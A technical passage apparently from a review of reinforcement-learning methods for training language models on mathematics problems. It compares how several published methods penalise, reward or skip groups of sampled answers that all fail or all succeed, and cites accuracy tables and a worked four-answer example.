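### Where the probability goes

When an update makes the sampled answers less likely, other answers have to become more likely, and on a hard problem most of those are wrong too. Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a problem, with a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each. After an all-fail group, one step of size 1 changes each answer's score by its probability minus its share of the group. The table shows the effect of two possible groups of four:

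| Answer | Before | After sampling A, A, A, B | After sampling A, B, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00% | 1.07% | 0.94% |
| Wrong answer A | 50.0% | 41.2% | 59.6% |
| Wrong answer B | 30.0% | 33.4% | 22.8% |
| Wrong answer C | 19.0% | 24.3% | 16.6% |

In the first case, nearly all of the probability taken from A goes to B and C, even though B was also penalised. In the second case, A's share of the group is smaller than its probability, so A becomes *more* likely and the correct answer less likely.

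Averaged over all-fail groups, steps as large as those in the table would lower the correct answer's probability by about 0.8% of its value. With much smaller steps, as in real training, its probability rises on average, but the standard deviation of the change is about 4.6 times the average rise. The total gain therefore takes roughly 21 groups, or 86 rollouts, to match the noise, and the model needs only about 100 rollouts for its first success. On the hardest problems, waiting for a correct answer takes fewer rollouts than finding one by elimination. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.1%, the gain per group would be ten times smaller with about the same noise, so the gain would take about 8,600 rollouts to match the noise, compared with 1,000 for a first success.

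A uniform penalty on failed answers raises each unsampled answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so it mainly pushes the model toward answers it was already fairly likely to give. *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarises earlier work on penalties as moving probability toward other plausible solutions. This helps exploration if a correct solution is among them, but it won't lead the model to a method it would almost never write.

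A real language model has no separate score for each answer. It uses the same weights for all of them, so penalising a failed solution can also make correct solutions that start the same way less likely, and the probability they lose may go to text that isn't an answer. Prakash and Buvanesh blamed large penalties for the degenerate text they saw in best-of-N training. But shared weights can also make penalties more useful. If failures on many different problems have a fault in common, such as a missing answer format, the penalties against it add up while much of the noise averages out.

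### A large gain on easy problems

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with several types of advantage. The group-mean version also divided by the standard deviation. They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Advantage | Group size | Runs | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 25.5% | – |
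| Group mean | 4 | 7 | 28.4% | 26.5–30.6% |
| Sign | 4 | 7 | 73.8% | 64.6–90.1% |
| Group mean | 8 | 7 | 81.7% | 80.9–82.2% |
| Sign | 8 | 5 | 85.8% | 82.6–93.6% |

The 45-point gap with groups of four is far too large to be chance, but the average updates don't explain it. Nie and colleagues calculate that, at $p=0.25$, the average update is $2.0\,\nabla p$ for Sign and $1.4\,\nabla p$ for the group mean. They argue that learning depends less on the average than on how many groups produce any update. In one of the group-mean runs, 55% of groups were all-fail and another 14.5% were all-correct.

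The untrained model's scores suggest another explanation. It scored only 25.5% with greedy decoding, but 81.4% when Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 of the test questions. Training allowed only 256 tokens, and the greedy evaluation looked for the answer after a particular marker. Many of the failures were probably unfinished or badly formatted answers to problems the model could solve. Penalties can quickly correct a fault that many answers share.

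On the sampled test, the gap between Sign and the group mean was only eight points (93.2% against 85.3%). At pass@100, the gap was less than one question out of 200 (99.4% against 99.0%), so there is little evidence that the penalties led the model to solve new problems.

The runs with groups of eight also used a shorter token limit and different batch settings, so the larger groups may not be the only reason the group mean recovered. When Nie and colleagues tested three of these models per method on MATH-500, the group mean scored 32.0%, 32.0% and 32.8%, while Sign scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%. The spread in Sign's scores is what one would expect from a noisier update. Sign also failed to improve Qwen3.5-2B, which they say almost never solved most of the problems.

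### Penalties from imaginary rewards

He and colleagues arrive at a uniform penalty by another route, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). When all the rewards in a group are equal, the trainer adds $K$ virtual rewards, with no answers behind them, before it computes the mean and standard deviation. For an all-fail group, these are

$$v_k = 0.1\cdot\frac{K-k+1}{K}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

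The real rewards of zero are now below the mean, so every failed answer gets the same negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 0.1, just as it cancelled the weight $\lambda$ on partial credit, so only $K$ affects the size of the penalty. In a group of eight, each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 with one virtual reward and −0.81 with eight. AVSPO uses a larger $K$ when a larger share of the batch's groups have equal rewards, and adds no virtual rewards when that share is below a moving threshold. In an all-correct group, the virtual rewards are below 1, so the answers get a positive advantage.

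He and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the update relative to GRPO. For a fixed penalty $a$, though, all-fail groups contribute $a\,q^{G-1}\nabla p$ on average, which points in the right direction for each problem. The bias comes from giving hard problems more weight, which may be desirable. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that extra weight on problems with low or even zero observed success particularly benefits training from scratch.

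He and colleagues tested the two halves of AVSPO separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs each:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.6% |
| Virtual rewards in all-correct groups only | 60.8% |
| Virtual rewards in all-fail groups only | 63.2% |
| Both | 67.2% |

The 4.6-point gain from all-fail groups alone is the clearest evidence that a uniform penalty can help. On the 7-billion-parameter version, full AVSPO reached 74.1%. Discarding zero-advantage groups without replacing them gave 67.1%, and DAPO's dynamic sampling gave 68.3% with 1.8 times as many rollouts.

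However, something in this training setup seems to have harmed the models. On GSM8K, five of the six models trained with AVSPO scored lower than before training. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 86.3% to 69.7% with AVSPO and to 65.3% with plain GRPO. AVSPO may therefore lead GRPO partly because it did less damage.

### Sparing the uncertain tokens

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, give different tokens of a failed answer different penalties. Their method, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), uses the entropy $H_{i,t}$ of the model's next-token distribution, which is high where the model is undecided about what to write. In an all-fail group, token $t$ of rollout $i$ gets the advantage

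$$A_{i,t} = -\alpha\Big(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\Big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. The token with the highest entropy gets no penalty, and tokens that the model was sure of get the largest. Le and colleagues reason that undecided tokens are often the points where a solution branches, and that the model should stay free to try those branches again. In an all-correct group the advantage is $+\alpha H_{i,t}$, and mixed groups get the usual GRPO advantages.

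If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of its log-probability is small, so even a large penalty hardly changes that probability. Because tokens no longer count equally, the average update also need not point along $\nabla p$.

Le and colleagues trained two models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 33.9% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.9% to 55.1% on Qwen3-8B-Base. Pass@8 rose by 4.6 and 3.9 points respectively. The larger model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so nearly all of its early groups were all-fail. Its accuracy dropped sharply at first under GRPO but rose steadily under RL-ZVP. Dynamic sampling reached 49.6%, even with over five times as many rollouts. This is surprisingly weak compared with the gain that *DAPO* reported.

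They removed parts of the method only on the smaller model. The table gives averages over three benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% | 66.4% |
| +1 and −1 in zero-advantage groups, no entropy | 46.9% | 66.1% |
| Entropy-scaled penalties in all-fail groups only | 47.3% | 66.7% |
| Entropy-scaled rewards in all-correct groups only | 47.8% | 66.3% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9% | 69.8% |

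A uniform penalty and reward of 1 did no better than GRPO, and the scaled penalties alone added only half a point. About 70% of the full method's gain in accuracy came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

It is also unclear whether entropy itself matters. If an answer's highest entropy is 2, no token gets a penalty above 0.2, so the version without entropy may have done worse because its penalties were larger. Penalty size seems to matter, since RL-ZVP's lead over GRPO disappeared at both $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. A uniform penalty of about 0.1 would have been a fairer comparison.

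*Beyond Entropy* (2026) questions whether entropy indicates which tokens are correct and proposes a different measure. In runs that used only zero-advantage groups, its method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. Another method, LENS, penalises a whole answer more when the model is more confident in it, according to *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). This would help in the second group of the four-answer example, where penalties on less likely answers made the most likely wrong answer even more likely.

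### The case for skipping these groups

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested the same +1 and −1 under the name Reinforce and reached the opposite conclusion. They used groups of four, as Nie and colleagues did in their main experiment, but tuned the training settings separately for each method. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

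| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 in every group | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| +1 and −1 in mixed groups only | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answers only | 56.1% | 27.6% |

Skipping the groups with equal rewards improved both models and raised their performance to GRPO's level. Xiong and colleagues conclude from further experiments that all-fail groups in particular caused the harm, and that most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring them. They suggest that training on failures is less stable than training on successes because a wrong final answer is too coarse a reason to unlearn a whole solution.

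Failed answers in mixed groups were still useful. RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, was faster at first, but the model's output soon lost variety and GRPO overtook RAFT.

The noise calculation fits this result better than it fits the gain on GSM8K. This may be because formatting errors have a common remedy, while wrong solutions to many different mathematics problems mostly don't. No experiment has tested this explanation.

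Pang and colleagues also defend zero advantages in all-fail groups, saying that these avoid "spurious updates", but don't compare them with penalties. Another of their results suggests that such comparisons can be noisy. They scored each wrong answer $-\lambda$ before applying GRPO's usual scaling, which cancels $\lambda$ almost exactly. Yet changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 raised accuracy on MATH500 from 58.3% to 65.6%. They attribute the gain to better numerical stability, but the constant $\epsilon$ in the scaling was only one millionth, so chance differences between runs seem more likely. A gain of a few points from a single run with penalties is therefore weak evidence that penalties help.

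### Uniform penalties compared with partial credit

A uniform penalty can't rank one failed answer above another by mistake. Suppose strategy A always passes 80% of the tests, while a version of strategy B passes all of them 1% of the time and none otherwise. Under the Sign advantage, A programs always get −1 and B programs average −0.98, so the average update favours B, the only strategy that ever succeeds. If the reward were the test pass rate, the average update would favour A.

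But the Sign advantage is only 0.02 higher on average for B, while individual B programs get either −1 or +1. The model would have to write thousands of B programs before the difference was distinguishable from noise, and by then it would have produced dozens of full passes. The test pass rate distinguishes the two strategies after a few programs. That speed is harmful here, but it helped on the coloured-tape puzzles, where partly correct programs led toward full solutions.
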